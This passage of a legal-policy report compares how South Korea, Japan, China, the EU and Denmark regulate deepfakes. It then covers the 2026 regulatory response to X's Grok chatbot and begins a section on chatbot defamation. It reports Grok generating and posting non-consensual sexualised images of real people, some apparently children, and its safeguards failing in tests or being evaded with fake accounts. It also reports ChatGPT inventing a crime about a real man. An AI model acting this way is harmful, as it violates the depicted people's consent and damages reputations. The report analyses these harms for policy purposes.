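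| The same fake with the genitals pixelated | Guilty | Guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Explicit fake of a performer who agreed to it | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Explicit image of a person who does not exist | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |

The performer's case best shows the difference between a law about consent and one about morals, because her agreement makes the image lawful under Article 14-2 but makes no difference to an obscenity charge. Defamation law leads to the same result as the Korean offence in most of these cases, but for a different reason, since consent matters there only indirectly, through what viewers come to believe about her.

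A consent-based offence also requires a real person who could have refused, whereas obscenity law does not require a victim. A district court in Goyang, near Seoul, acquitted a man accused of sharing AI-generated nudes in a Telegram room, because the evidence did not establish that the images depicted any real woman.

In 2026 ten lawmakers from South Korea's ruling party proposed to close this gap by extending the sex-crimes statute to fictional people who could pass for real ones. Jung reports that the penalties would match those for fakes of real people, including up to three years in prison for possession or viewing. The sponsors say that such images cause "sexual humiliation or disgust", an argument closer to public morals than to consent. Their better argument is that prosecutors cannot always trace the face in a realistic image, and a defendant can claim that he invented the person.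 That might justify an offence of distributing such images, but it is a poor reason to imprison someone for viewing an image of a fictional person.

### Japan's patchwork in 2026

In August 2026 Tokyo police arrested a 32-year-old man from Himeji over fake nudes of female athletes. He said he had processed about 300 images and had chosen track uniforms because they were easy to edit, according to The Tokyo Reporter's *Hyogo man accused of creating AI deepfake porn of woman* (2026). The charges depended on the victims' ages, with police using defamation for a woman in her forties and child pornography law for the minors, as Tokyo Weekender explained. The source photograph of the woman was taken in her first year of middle school.

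The law is uncertain even when the image depicts a child. The child pornography statute requires an image of a real child's body, so a child's face on an adult's body may fall outside it. In one case, police referred a junior high school boy to prosecutors for defamation after he made a fake nude of a classmate and shared it with friends, according to Asia News Network's *Some minors in Japan using AI to generate sexual images of peers*. But in June 2026, a court in Nagoya sentenced a former teacher under the child pornography law for possessing AI-generated images, the first such sentence in Japan.

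Police handled 123 cases of sexual deepfakes of children in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Jiji Press' *Child Sexual Deepfakes More than Double in Japan in 1st Half* (2026). In 83 of them, the suspect was a classmate or attended the same school. By the end of June, police had referred only two people to prosecutors, according to Akiyama's (秋山, 2026) *「好きな子をAV女優に」*, a blog post about a face-swapping service advertised as a way to turn "the girl you like" into a porn actress. Akiyama suspects that police often cannot tell which crime, if any, someone who makes a deepfake has committed. That is plausible, but other factors could also explain the few referrals. Police had confirmed the use of AI or an editing app in only 38 of the cases, and many of the suspects were schoolchildren, whom the authorities may prefer to deal with outside the courts.

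By early December 2026, Japan had not enacted a national offence for sexual deepfakes. In May 2025, the minister Minoru Kiuchi told the Diet that the government would apply existing laws first. According to *性的ディープフェイクへAI法でどう対応するか* (国会まるごとナビ), a digest of the debate, officials could use the new AI law, which had no penalties, to investigate and give guidance in cases that existing laws could not easily reach.

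Since then there have been several proposals and one relevant new law, none of which creates such an offence:

- In April 2026 the ruling Liberal Democratic Party asked the government to study penalties for AI companies that ignore official requests, citing deepfakes and copyright infringement, as UPI's *Japan ruling party seeks AI penalties over deepfakes, piracy* (2026) reported.
- In July an advisory panel suggested penalties for social media companies that fail to protect children. The government is preparing legislation for 2027, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Penalties for Social Media over Child Safety* (2026).
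- On 27 November the government outlined a bill to add penalties to the AI law. The main duty described in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) is to prevent cyberattacks.
- A new election law will require people to label realistic AI images in online campaign material from March 2027, according to the communications ministry's (総務省) outline.

Only local government has acted directly. Tottori Prefecture fines residents who make or share AI-altered sexual images of real minors.

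The election law suggests that something other than constitutional limits has kept Japan from regulating sexual deepfakes. Political speech is usually the hardest kind to regulate, yet the Diet legislated on AI images there first. The law is also further evidence that lawmakers do not simply respond to the most common harm.

### How much the label explains

The difference in penalties for a fake of an adult comes almost directly from the choice of label.

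| Conduct | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing | Up to 7 years | Up to 3 years (defamation) or 2 years (obscenity) |
| Selling | At least 3 years | The same as for sharing |
| Making and keeping | Up to 7 years | No offence, unless the maker means to sell it |
| Possessing or viewing | Up to 3 years | No offence, unless the owner means to sell it |

The victim's standing also depends on the crime category. In South Korea, she is the victim of a sex crime, and the police can act without a complaint from her. In Japan, a defamation case generally requires her to complain first, which she cannot do if she does not know the image exists. In an obscenity case there, she is at most a witness, even if her face appears in thousands of images.

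Numbers of reported cases are much harder to compare. South Korean police recorded 812 cases in less than nine months of 2024, while Japanese police handled 114 in all of 2025, although Japan has more than twice as many people. But the Japanese total includes only cases with child victims. Cases with adult victims fall under defamation, obscenity or copyright, and there seems to be no national total for them. Cases are easier to count when they have their own offence, so the difference in legal categories may account for some of the apparent gap.

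The legal category cannot explain the 2024 surge in sexual deepfake cases in South Korea, which happened entirely under the 2020 version of the law. More likely causes are Telegram groups, better software and publicity that encouraged victims to come forward. The category also doesn't explain why so many Koreans appear in sexual deepfakes. Lee (이, 2024) cites a 2023 count by an American security company, three years after the Korean offence took effect, in which Koreans made up 53% of the people targeted. Singers were 58% of all targets, which suggests that the worldwide popularity of Korean pop music is a factor, and some of the makers probably live abroad. Many of the known suspects in both South Korea and Japan are young, although the two countries classify the conduct differently.

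It is less clear why the two countries used different labels. Bailie observes that countries tend to write new deepfake offences to fit their existing criminal law. In 2020, South Korea had a national sex crime of secret filming to build on, and Japan did not have one until 2023. If that was the obstacle, it no longer exists, and Japan could add a deepfake offence next to its filming law, as South Korea did when it added Article 14-2 after Article 14. But Japan already had a revenge porn law in 2020 and chose not to extend it, so the lack of a suitable category is at best part of the explanation.

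## Labelling rules in China and the European Union

China and the European Union (EU) both regulate synthetic media as a technology, whether or not anyone uses it to commit a crime. A company whose software generates images must mark even a harmless picture of a cat as artificial. In China the internet regulator leads enforcement, while in the EU national authorities of the kind that check product safety do most of the enforcement.

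### Fakes as a kind of rumour

China's first national rules on deepfakes were part of a wider regulation on online audio and video. Three agencies issued it in November 2019: the culture ministry, the broadcasting regulator and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and online content. According to TechNode's *China targets deepfake content with new regulation* (2019), platforms had to mark deepfakes clearly, and nobody could use the technology to create or spread fake news. If a user spread a rumour this way, the platform had to refute it and file a record with the authorities, according to China Law & Practice's *Provisions for the Administration of Online Audio and Video Information Services* (2020).

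Chinese officials could have treated deepfakes mainly as a privacy problem. Zao, an app that put users' faces into film scenes, became hugely popular in late August 2019, and most of the complaints were about the rights it claimed over their photographs. Within days the industry ministry summoned Zao's owner over data security. Legislators were also drafting a ban on using information technology to fake a person's likeness. The ban became Article 1019 of the Civil Code, which took effect in 2021 and allows the person shown to sue.

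Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, traces China's main system to the Communist Party's long-standing concern about who creates and spreads online content. Neither privacy nor likeness became its basis. Face-swap videos drew officials' attention to a new way of creating and spreading content.

CAC issued a draft of the next rules on its own in January 2022, and the industry and police ministries co-signed the final version that November. By then, Chinese technology companies had persuaded regulators to say "deep synthesis" instead of the more ominous "deepfake". The new term also had a much wider scope, which included text, music and virtual scenes.

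The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), in force since 10 January 2023, put most of the duties on the companies that supply the tools. A provider must:

- verify each user's real identity, for example through a phone number
- review what users enter and what the software produces, and report illegal material
- attach a hidden mark to all output, and a conspicuous label to anything that might mislead the public, such as a cloned voice or a swapped face
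- prompt anyone who edits a face or voice to tell the person concerned and get consent
- refute false information made with its service and report it to the authorities.

Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also register with the authorities. Officials can enforce these duties without proving what a user intended. They need only find that a label is missing or that the provider did not carry out a review, so the rules are far easier to enforce against a toolmaker than US fraud law.

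### Labels that stay with the file

A hidden mark is of little use if nobody looks for it. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) therefore gave platforms the job of checking. The process has four steps:

1. The company that generates a file writes into its metadata (descriptive data stored in the file) that the content is synthetic, along with the company's name or code and a reference number.
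2. A user who posts the file must declare that it is synthetic.
3. The platform reads the metadata. If it finds the mark, it tells viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no mark but the user has declared the content, it says that the content may be. If there is neither but the platform detects other signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected.
4. The platform adds its own name or code and a reference number to the metadata.

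These records can also help officials trace a file to the service that made it and the platforms that carried it. A user can ask a provider for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must first explain the user's duties and then keep a log for at least six months.

| Rules | In force from | Issued by | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online audio and video | 1 January 2020 | CAC, culture ministry, broadcasting regulator | Platforms mark fakes and refute rumours |
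| Deep synthesis | 10 January 2023 | CAC, industry ministry, police ministry | Toolmakers verify users, review content and mark output |
| Labelling | 1 September 2025 | CAC, industry ministry, police ministry, broadcasting regulator | Platforms check for marks and users declare synthetic content |

The CAC is the only agency that issued all three sets of rules, and the 2022 provisions put it in charge of planning and coordination. It leads largely because officials treated fakes as a matter of information control, which the Carnegie Endowment (2023) calls a central goal of China's main rules on algorithms and AI. If officials had seen deepfakes chiefly as a data security problem, the industry ministry would have had a good claim to lead, and if they had seen them as fraud, the police would have had a better one.

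The 2025 measures also build on the 2022 provisions, using Article 17 to define when a visible label is necessary and the existing registration system to check compliance. This resembles the reinforcement that Pierson describes, but it is weak evidence that the first choice caused the later ones. The party's concern about online content predated deepfakes and was just as strong in 2025, so CAC might well have ended up in charge even if another agency had acted first.

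### A product rule in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and legislators adopted in 2024, follows the pattern of product safety law. It bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems and leaves the rest mostly unregulated. It puts deepfakes in a middle group, where the main requirement is disclosure.

*What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (Meding and Sorge, 2024) divides the Act's definition into four conditions. AI must have generated or manipulated the content. The content must be an image, audio or video. It must resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events, and it must "falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". A realistic AI-generated image of an explosion at a real airport therefore counts even if nobody is in it, but one of a unicorn does not, because unicorns don't exist.

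Article 50 divides disclosure duties between providers and deployers. Providers, the companies that develop AI systems or have them developed, must mark synthetic output, including text, in a machine-readable form under Article 50(2). Deployers, who use the systems, must disclose that a deepfake is artificial under Article 50(4). If the work is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, they can do this in a way that does not spoil it. Article 50(4) also has a separate rule for AI-written text on matters of public interest.

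The EU AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity. An advertising agency must disclose a deepfake of a footballer, but a man who makes a deepfake of his former girlfriend at home generally does not have to. In China, he would have to declare the deepfake when he posted it.

Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, and deepfakes made before that month do not need a label. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that had taken effect a week before Article 50, postponed other parts of the Act. Most high-risk duties moved to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as lifts moved to August 2028, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?*. The transparency duties stayed largely the same. However, systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the duty on machine-readable marking, according to Reed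 Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. A new ban on AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images began to apply on the same day.

Each member state chooses its own market surveillance authorities to enforce Article 50. These authorities belong to the same supervisory system as the offices that check toys and electrical goods. The Commission's AI Office has a role when one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, as with many chatbots. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

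The EU started from an older category, but it was product regulation rather than a crime. That choice gave authority to officials who are used to dealing with manufacturers and have little experience with the people shown in the pictures.

### Who bears the burden of labelling

One objection to labelling duties is that they fall mainly on people who do nothing wrong. Meding and Sorge show how hard it is to separate deepfakes from ordinary photographs. Some Samsung phones recognise the moon and add detail the camera did not capture. Google's "Best Take" feature combines faces from several shots of a group so that everyone is smiling with their eyes open. The result looks authentic and resembles real people, but they never all looked that way at the same moment.

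Article 50(2) exempts systems that assist with "standard editing" or do not substantially alter the input, but the Act defines neither phrase. Regulators who read the exemption narrowly may apply the labelling rule to a wedding photographer's routine group portrait, while those who read it broadly may exempt a manipulative edit. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) notes that the Commission has since issued guidelines and that there is a code of practice. Some of these cases may therefore be clearer now than they were in 2024.

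Legislators delayed much of the AI Act in 2026 after complaints about its cost, but made only a small concession on labels. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), the Omnibus changed timelines and administrative burdens elsewhere but left the substance of the transparency duties unaltered. The Commission had wanted a February 2027 deadline for existing systems to add machine-readable marks, and legislators settled on December 2026.

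In China, the label is probably the lightest burden on a satirist. To make a lawful cartoon, he must first prove his identity to a company that reviews what he types and can close his account. Any rule that relies on the provider to judge content will also catch some people who are merely unpopular with the government.

The first argument for labels is that the company that generates an image knows it is synthetic, while everyone who receives it later has to guess. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor quoted in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, says the aim is to limit false and harmful information without spoiling the service for users. In the state-run Global Times' *China releases notice requiring AI-generated content be properly labelled*, Li Zonghui, another Chinese legal academic, says AI content often contains invented facts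 and references. Labels can also be added automatically, so honest users may have little to do.

This is a good argument for hidden marks, which barely burden users and help platforms sort large amounts of material. It is a weaker argument for putting visible labels on everything. A fraudster can take a screenshot, which usually removes the metadata, or run a free model that never adds a mark. Viewers who are used to labels may trust an unlabelled fake more than before. People will also probably stop reading labels if every improved holiday photo has one.

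### When everyone knows the picture is fake

Labelling a picture as artificial informs viewers but does much less for the person in a sexual deepfake, who usually objects that somebody made or shared it without her consent. One person Anthony Rotondo depicted felt violated by a video she called clearly fake. Meding and Sorge report that several scholars had criticised the AI Act's transparency duties for protecting the audience and neglecting the victims.

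A website could sell sexual fakes of real women, mark each one correctly and comply with Article 50. The mark might help a woman prove that a picture of her is fake or, in China, help police find the service that made it. But she could not use Article 50 to have the picture removed.

The Chinese rules are broader because providers may not let people use their services to make illegal content, and pornography is illegal in China with or without a label. But her consent is irrelevant to that ban, as it is under Japan's obscenity law. The duty to prompt users about consent is closer to her complaint, but a provider can meet it by displaying a message, and the provisions do not explicitly require it to check the answer.

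The EU dealt with consent in a separate law, Directive 2024/1385 on violence against women. Member states have until 14 June 2027 to criminalise producing or altering material so that a person appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, and then making it accessible to the public without that person's consent, when this is likely to cause them serious harm. The maximum sentence must be at least one year in prison. Member states must also provide for the prompt removal of such material. Denmark is exempt from the directive because it has an opt-out from EU criminal law.

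The police and prosecutors of 26 countries will therefore enforce the rule on sexual deepfakes, while market surveillance authorities enforce the rule on labels. Much of this division comes from the EU's limited powers. The AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate the internal market. The EU's power to define crimes covers only a short list of serious cross-border offences. Image abuse is not on the list, so in 2022 the Commission based its proposal for the new offence on "computer crime", which is on the list. This supports the constitutional explanation for using old categories, although the constraint here was the division of powers between the EU and its members, not free speech.

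The directive's minimum rules do not require countries to punish someone who makes a fake but does not share it, and the phrase "sexually explicit activities" may not cover a fake image that only shows someone nude. It is also unclear whether labelling a fake avoids liability. The offence has no exception for labelled fakes, but an explanatory recital describes deepfakes as material that would falsely appear authentic, so a defendant might argue that an obvious caption puts his video outside the law.

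France has a general deepfake offence and a separate one for sexual deepfakes. The general offence, summarised in IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), applies to content published without the person's consent if its artificial nature is neither obvious nor expressly stated, so a caption disclosing it is a defence. The sexual deepfake offence applies even to labelled content. Italy instead passed a single offence in 2025 for harmful AI fakes that could deceive people about whether they are genuine. A clearly labelled sexual fake may fall outside it, and Italian prosecutors would then need another law.

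### Denmark's copyright proposal

In June 2025, a broad group of Danish political parties agreed on a plan to regulate realistic fakes, sexual or not, through the Copyright Act. Under the draft summarised by IP Helpdesk, nobody could publish a realistic digital imitation of another person's appearance or voice without that person's consent. Performers would have a further right against imitations of their performances.

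The government missed its planned date of 1 July 2026 for the law to take effect. Culture minister Zenia Stampe introduced a bill on 8 October and hoped it would apply from the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). No final vote is known to have taken place by early December. Stampe said somebody had turned her profile picture into a video in which she seemed to speak. She added that she finds such a video a serious intrusion even if the word "satire" appears at the end.

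Satire would remain legal under the bill, and courts would decide difficult cases. But Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reported that this exception does not apply to misinformation that poses serious dangers to others. The Danish think tank Justitia had objected to similar wording in the earlier draft because Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation", according to a question in the parliamentary culture committee's record, Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*. The objection is reasonable, since a politician could use the vague wording to demand the removal of a hostile parody.

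Other critics accept the aim but object to using copyright law. A second committee question, in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025), cites the copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz, who called the idea right and the legal framework wrong. According to the question, copyright traditionally helps people share and license creative work, whereas the bill aims to stop sharing. Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026), in *Copyright or personality rights?*, go further and call the proposal fundamentally flawed in concept and purpose. A face is not a creative work, and a law on privacy or personality would describe the injury better.

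The copyright label still has practical advantages. It keeps the bill with the culture ministry, which is responsible for copyright. It also makes an unauthorised imitation illegal content, which people can report under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The Danish Ministry of Culture expects that platforms could face fines from Danish regulators or the Commission if they breach their duties under that law. The person depicted would not have to prove that the image was sexual, that it deceived anyone or that its maker meant harm.

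However, she would have to bring a civil case herself to obtain compensation, because the draft's protections carry no criminal penalties, according to Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that large platforms would have to block the fake only in Denmark, so a video blocked in Copenhagen could still be visible in Malmö, Sweden.

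## Grok's sexualised images before many regulators in 2026

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Users would reply to a woman's picture with requests such as "put her in a bikini", and the Grok account would post an altered version in the same thread. Most of the source pictures were ordinary photos people had posted online, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*.

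A single request to Grok on X both made the image and published it, unlike a request to a private nudification site, and this gave many different authorities a reason to act. The software and the conduct were much the same everywhere, so official responses differed mostly because of each country's laws and institutions.

### Three million images, or fewer

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days from 29 December (roughly 270,000 a day), including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times, which counted only images of women, estimated 1.8 million in nine days (roughly 200,000 a day).

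In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) treats 23,000 as the minimum number of child sexual abuse images. But the Center extrapolated that figure from about 100 pictures in a sample of 20,000, so the true number could easily be a fifth higher or lower. Not every sexualised picture of a child meets the legal definition of abuse material, either. Neither total measures consent, and some of the pictures probably showed invented people or adults who had altered photos of themselves.

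The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire" and that 81% of those people appeared to be women.

### What X changed

X first blamed its users, warning at the start of January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The warning treated the problem as individual wrongdoing, which would be a matter for account moderators and the police. Most authorities that intervened looked instead at how the companies had designed and released the tool.

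On 9 January X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from the Grok account. Within a week it announced broader restrictions and said Grok would stop "undressing" real people in places where this was illegal, as IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reported.

The restrictions worked poorly at first. When Reuters reporters submitted photos of themselves and colleagues in a first round of tests, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, even when told that the people shown had not consented (Baig, 2026, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*). In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). SpaceX, which had bought Grok's developer, xAI,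 in February, estimated its legal risks from Grok at the equivalent of more than €460 million.

### Who acted, and under which law

| Authority and target | First formal step | Legal ground | Demand or question | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's IT ministry, against X | 2 January | Information Technology Act 2000 and rules of 2021 | Remove unlawful images, review Grok and report within 72 hours | X blocked about 3,500 items and deleted over 600 accounts, officials said |
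| Paris prosecutors, against X | 2 January, widening an existing inquiry | Criminal law on sexual deepfakes and child abuse images | Whether X or its managers committed or assisted crimes | Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February; no known trial |
| Indonesia's communications ministry, against Grok | 10 January | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 on online services | Explain the images and add safeguards | Access restored on 1 February, under monitoring |
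| Malaysia's communications commission, against Grok | 11 January, after two notices | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | Add effective safeguards | Access restored on 23 January |
| Ofcom, against X | 12 January | Online Safety Act 2023 | Whether X assessed and reduced the risk of illegal content | Narrowed on 14 October; no known finding |
| California's attorney general, against xAI | 14 January; letter on 16 January | State laws on sexual deepfakes, child abuse images and unfair competition | Stop making and distributing the images; respond within five days | No known ruling or settlement |
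| European Commission, against X | 26 January | Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Whether X assessed and reduced Grok's risks before and after release | Unfinished |
| Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), against X and xAI | 3 February | UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 | Whether the companies used personal data lawfully and built in safeguards | No known decision |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission, against X | 17 February | GDPR, Articles 5, 6, 25 and 35 | Whether X used personal data lawfully, built in protection and assessed the risks | No known decision |

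### Days to block, months to decide

All nine authorities took a first step within seven weeks. They differed more in what they could do before proving a breach. India's ministry could threaten X with the loss of its legal immunity for users' posts unless X replied satisfactorily. Indonesia and Malaysia could cut off access to Grok. Malaysian officials had already sent notices on 3 and 8 January and found X's replies inadequate because the company relied mainly on users to report bad images.

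Ofcom had no comparable shortcut. It contacted X on 5 January, opened its case a week later and then sent legally binding requests for information (Ofcom, 2026). Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom's researchers also tested Grok on X in February and March, using accounts it controlled. If the evidence shows a breach, Ofcom must send X a provisional notice and consider the company's response before deciding. Ofcom had not reached that stage when it last updated its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 14 October.

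That month, Ofcom narrowed its investigation, dropping the duties that specifically protect children. It had found that some accounts without a verified age could open pornography on X. The company fixed the fault, and Ofcom made no finding on whether the company had broken the law. The fault was unrelated to the Grok reports that had prompted the investigation.

Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, defended its pace before MPs. He asked what Grok had done and said that "until we got into the investigation, we did not know", according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). This is a reasonable defence of the first few months, because although anyone could see the images on X, Ofcom has to show that the company's systems were inadequate, and X can challenge a large fine in court. The defence is less persuasive after nine months without even a provisional finding.

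The blocks also stopped people from using Grok for lawful purposes, and governments could use the same powers against content they merely disliked. Ofcom can ask a court to block a service in Britain, but it called this a serious step because of the effect on free expression. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access based on new safeguards and promises, but the Reuters tests, published two days after Indonesia's decision, showed that such promises could be unreliable.

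It is hard to say which authority made X change course. X introduced its main restrictions within five days of Indonesia's block, and in the same week Ofcom opened a case and California announced its own. India had already issued its 72-hour demand. The combined pressure probably had an effect, but the dates do not show that blocking worked better than investigating.

### The generator and the platform

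Grok works both as an account on X and as a separate website and app. If a man posted a fake sexualised picture of a colleague on X, Ofcom could investigate how X handled it, but it could not investigate the creation of the same picture in the app if he never shared it. Ofcom was still considering whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography, so Digital Policy Alert goes slightly too far in summarising this as a finding that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction.

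The ICO could examine both pictures. Altering a photograph of an identifiable woman uses her personal data, whether or not anyone else sees the result. The ICO (2026) therefore opened investigations into X and xAI, covering Grok's technical design and use. Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* calls this "arguably the more straightforward regulatory path". It has not led to a faster decision, however, and the maximum fine is lower, at £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, compared with £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue under the Online Safety Act.

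Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads on X's data protection compliance for the whole EU because the company's European business is based in Dublin. Its inquiry uses nearly the same law as the ICO's, but names only X and covers only Grok's functions on the platform (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The regulator can still examine how those functions create images, because Article 25 of the GDPR requires companies to build data protection into their products.

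The Digital Services Act is an EU law that requires online platforms to act on illegal content they know about, and requires the largest ones to assess and reduce wider risks under the Commission's supervision. The Commission's case therefore concerns Grok as a feature of X. The Commission is investigating whether X sent it a risk assessment before releasing features that would greatly change the platform's risks, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Failing to send one could be a breach even if nobody had misused the features. But this duty would not apply to a company that offered the same generator without a large platform.

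California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could act directly against xAI, the maker of Grok. His letter to the company cited the state's civil law on sexual deepfakes, which legislators had changed the year before to let public prosecutors enforce it. Paris prosecutors could act against companies and individuals and have offices searched, but a criminal conviction requires more proof of knowledge or intent than a regulator usually needs.

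These differences count against two of the rival explanations for who regulates a problem. The harm was nearly identical everywhere, so it cannot explain why one regulator could examine the generator and another could not. Capacity explains little about the British split, since Ofcom had about 450 people working on online safety and was already investigating Grok on X. Parliament had defined Ofcom's work around the sharing of content, which excluded the app. This is good evidence that existing categories constrain officials in an emergency, but weaker evidence of path dependence, because nobody could have written and passed a new law in the first week of January, and Parliament has since allowed ministers to change Ofcom's remit.

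### Finding the person behind the prompt

British police have struggled with the cases that X's original framing would have left to them. By late September 2026, investigations of complaints by several women, including the campaigner Jess Davies, had not led to a prosecution. IBTimes UK's *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice* (2026) identifies anonymous accounts, missing information from X and suspects abroad as common obstacles.

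The public thread shows the request, the account name and the image, but police usually need X's records to connect the account to a person. If those records lead to another country, police also need help from its authorities. Ofcom can fine X for ignoring a request for information, but it uses that power to investigate the company.

xAI can trace some users. In July it sued a man already facing charges over sexual images of children, alleging that he had used fake accounts to get round Grok's safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *xAI Sues Grok User Already Charged with CSAM* (2026). Reports to the CyberTipline, an American clearing house for suspected child sexual exploitation, had helped to start the criminal investigation. US law requires online companies to report apparent child abuse images there. It has no equivalent reporting duty for a fake of an adult, so a British detective has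 to ask for the evidence in each case.

The British offence of requesting a sexual fake fits a Grok prompt almost exactly, but it took effect on 6 February, after the worst weeks. Sharing a fake was already a crime, but in a typical thread the Grok account posted the picture, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the user shared it by asking for it. A picture of someone in an ordinary bikini may also not count as "intimate" under English law, which covers people who are exposed or wearing only underwear.

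A civil claim against the company doesn't require identifying the user. Jess Asato, a Labour MP, said in June that she was suing xAI over fake bikini pictures of her made after she criticised deepfake pornography, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UK Lawmaker Says She Is Suing Elon Musk's Company* (2026). Her claim, for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law, also covers a video that seems to show someone drugging her with chloroform to assault her. She wants the court to make xAI install permanent safeguards, InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026) reported.

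Her lawyers say that Grok's internal instructions forbade it to assist crime but placed no limits on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes. If the court accepts that account, xAI will find it harder to blame only the user, because it chose those instructions. xAI could still reply that allowing fictional content did not mean allowing depictions of a real woman.

### The EU's ban and the other new laws

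The EU responded by adding a prohibition to its AI Act through the Digital Omnibus. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. As the European Parliament described the agreement in May, it prohibits three things:

- selling or supplying an AI system in the EU for the purpose of making such content
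- selling or supplying one that lacks reasonable safety measures against making it
- using an AI system to make it.

The second prohibition matters most for Grok. When British ministers announced a planned ban in January, Burton asked in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes* whether it would cover a general-purpose system. A company cannot escape the EU ban merely by showing that its chatbot has other uses, because the quality of its safeguards matters too. It will be hard to decide which safeguards count as reasonable. Reuters' results from February would look bad for almost any company, but a generator that fails once in ten thousand attempts could still produce 20 or more fakes a day if people asked as often as they did at the height of the episode.

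The AI Act's exemption for personal use also applies to the third prohibition and narrows it. If a man makes a fake of his neighbour at home, police would generally have to deal with him under national criminal law.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or should enforce the rules it already has. For Grok on X, the case for enforcement is strong, since the Commission had authority from the start and was still investigating ten months later. A new rule was more useful for standalone generators, which the Digital Services Act's duties on large platforms do not cover.

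The ban gives more work to bodies already in charge under the AI Act. National market surveillance authorities will enforce most of it, although the Commission's AI Office would probably supervise Grok, because xAI also developed the underlying model. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the limit for breaking the labelling rules. Authority has shifted slightly, because product safety officials can now act on a sexual harm that had mainly concerned police, data protection authorities and platform regulators, all of which keep their existing powers.

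India and Britain also built on existing arrangements. In February India's IT ministry gave platforms two hours, down from 24, to remove intimate images after a complaint. It made the change within the same rules it had cited against X. Its related plan to label AI content dated from October 2025, before the Grok episode. In Britain the police became responsible for the new offences, while Ofcom used its existing powers to press platforms to detect known intimate images. The proposal to bring standalone chatbots under Ofcom would go further by letting the regulator act on an image before anyone shares it.

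## False statements by chatbots and agents as defamation

Chatbots sometimes invent crimes and attribute them to real people. Legislatures have mostly not decided who should deal with this, so it has depended on where the people accused complain. In the United States they have sued for defamation, and no agency investigates those claims or acts for the victim. A Norwegian man instead complained that a chatbot's output about him was inaccurate personal data, which brought in a regulator.

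### Why Mark Walters lost

On 3 May 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit by a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. ChatGPT also described a second case, in which the group's founder was suing the radio host Mark Walters, whom it called the group's former treasurer, for embezzlement, and it supplied the text of the complaint. No such case existed and Walters had never been treasurer, according to Walters's *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

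Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, identifies three independent grounds:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact.
- Walters had shown neither negligence nor "actual malice", the knowing or reckless falsehood that a public figure must prove.
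- He had not shown any loss for which he could recover damages.

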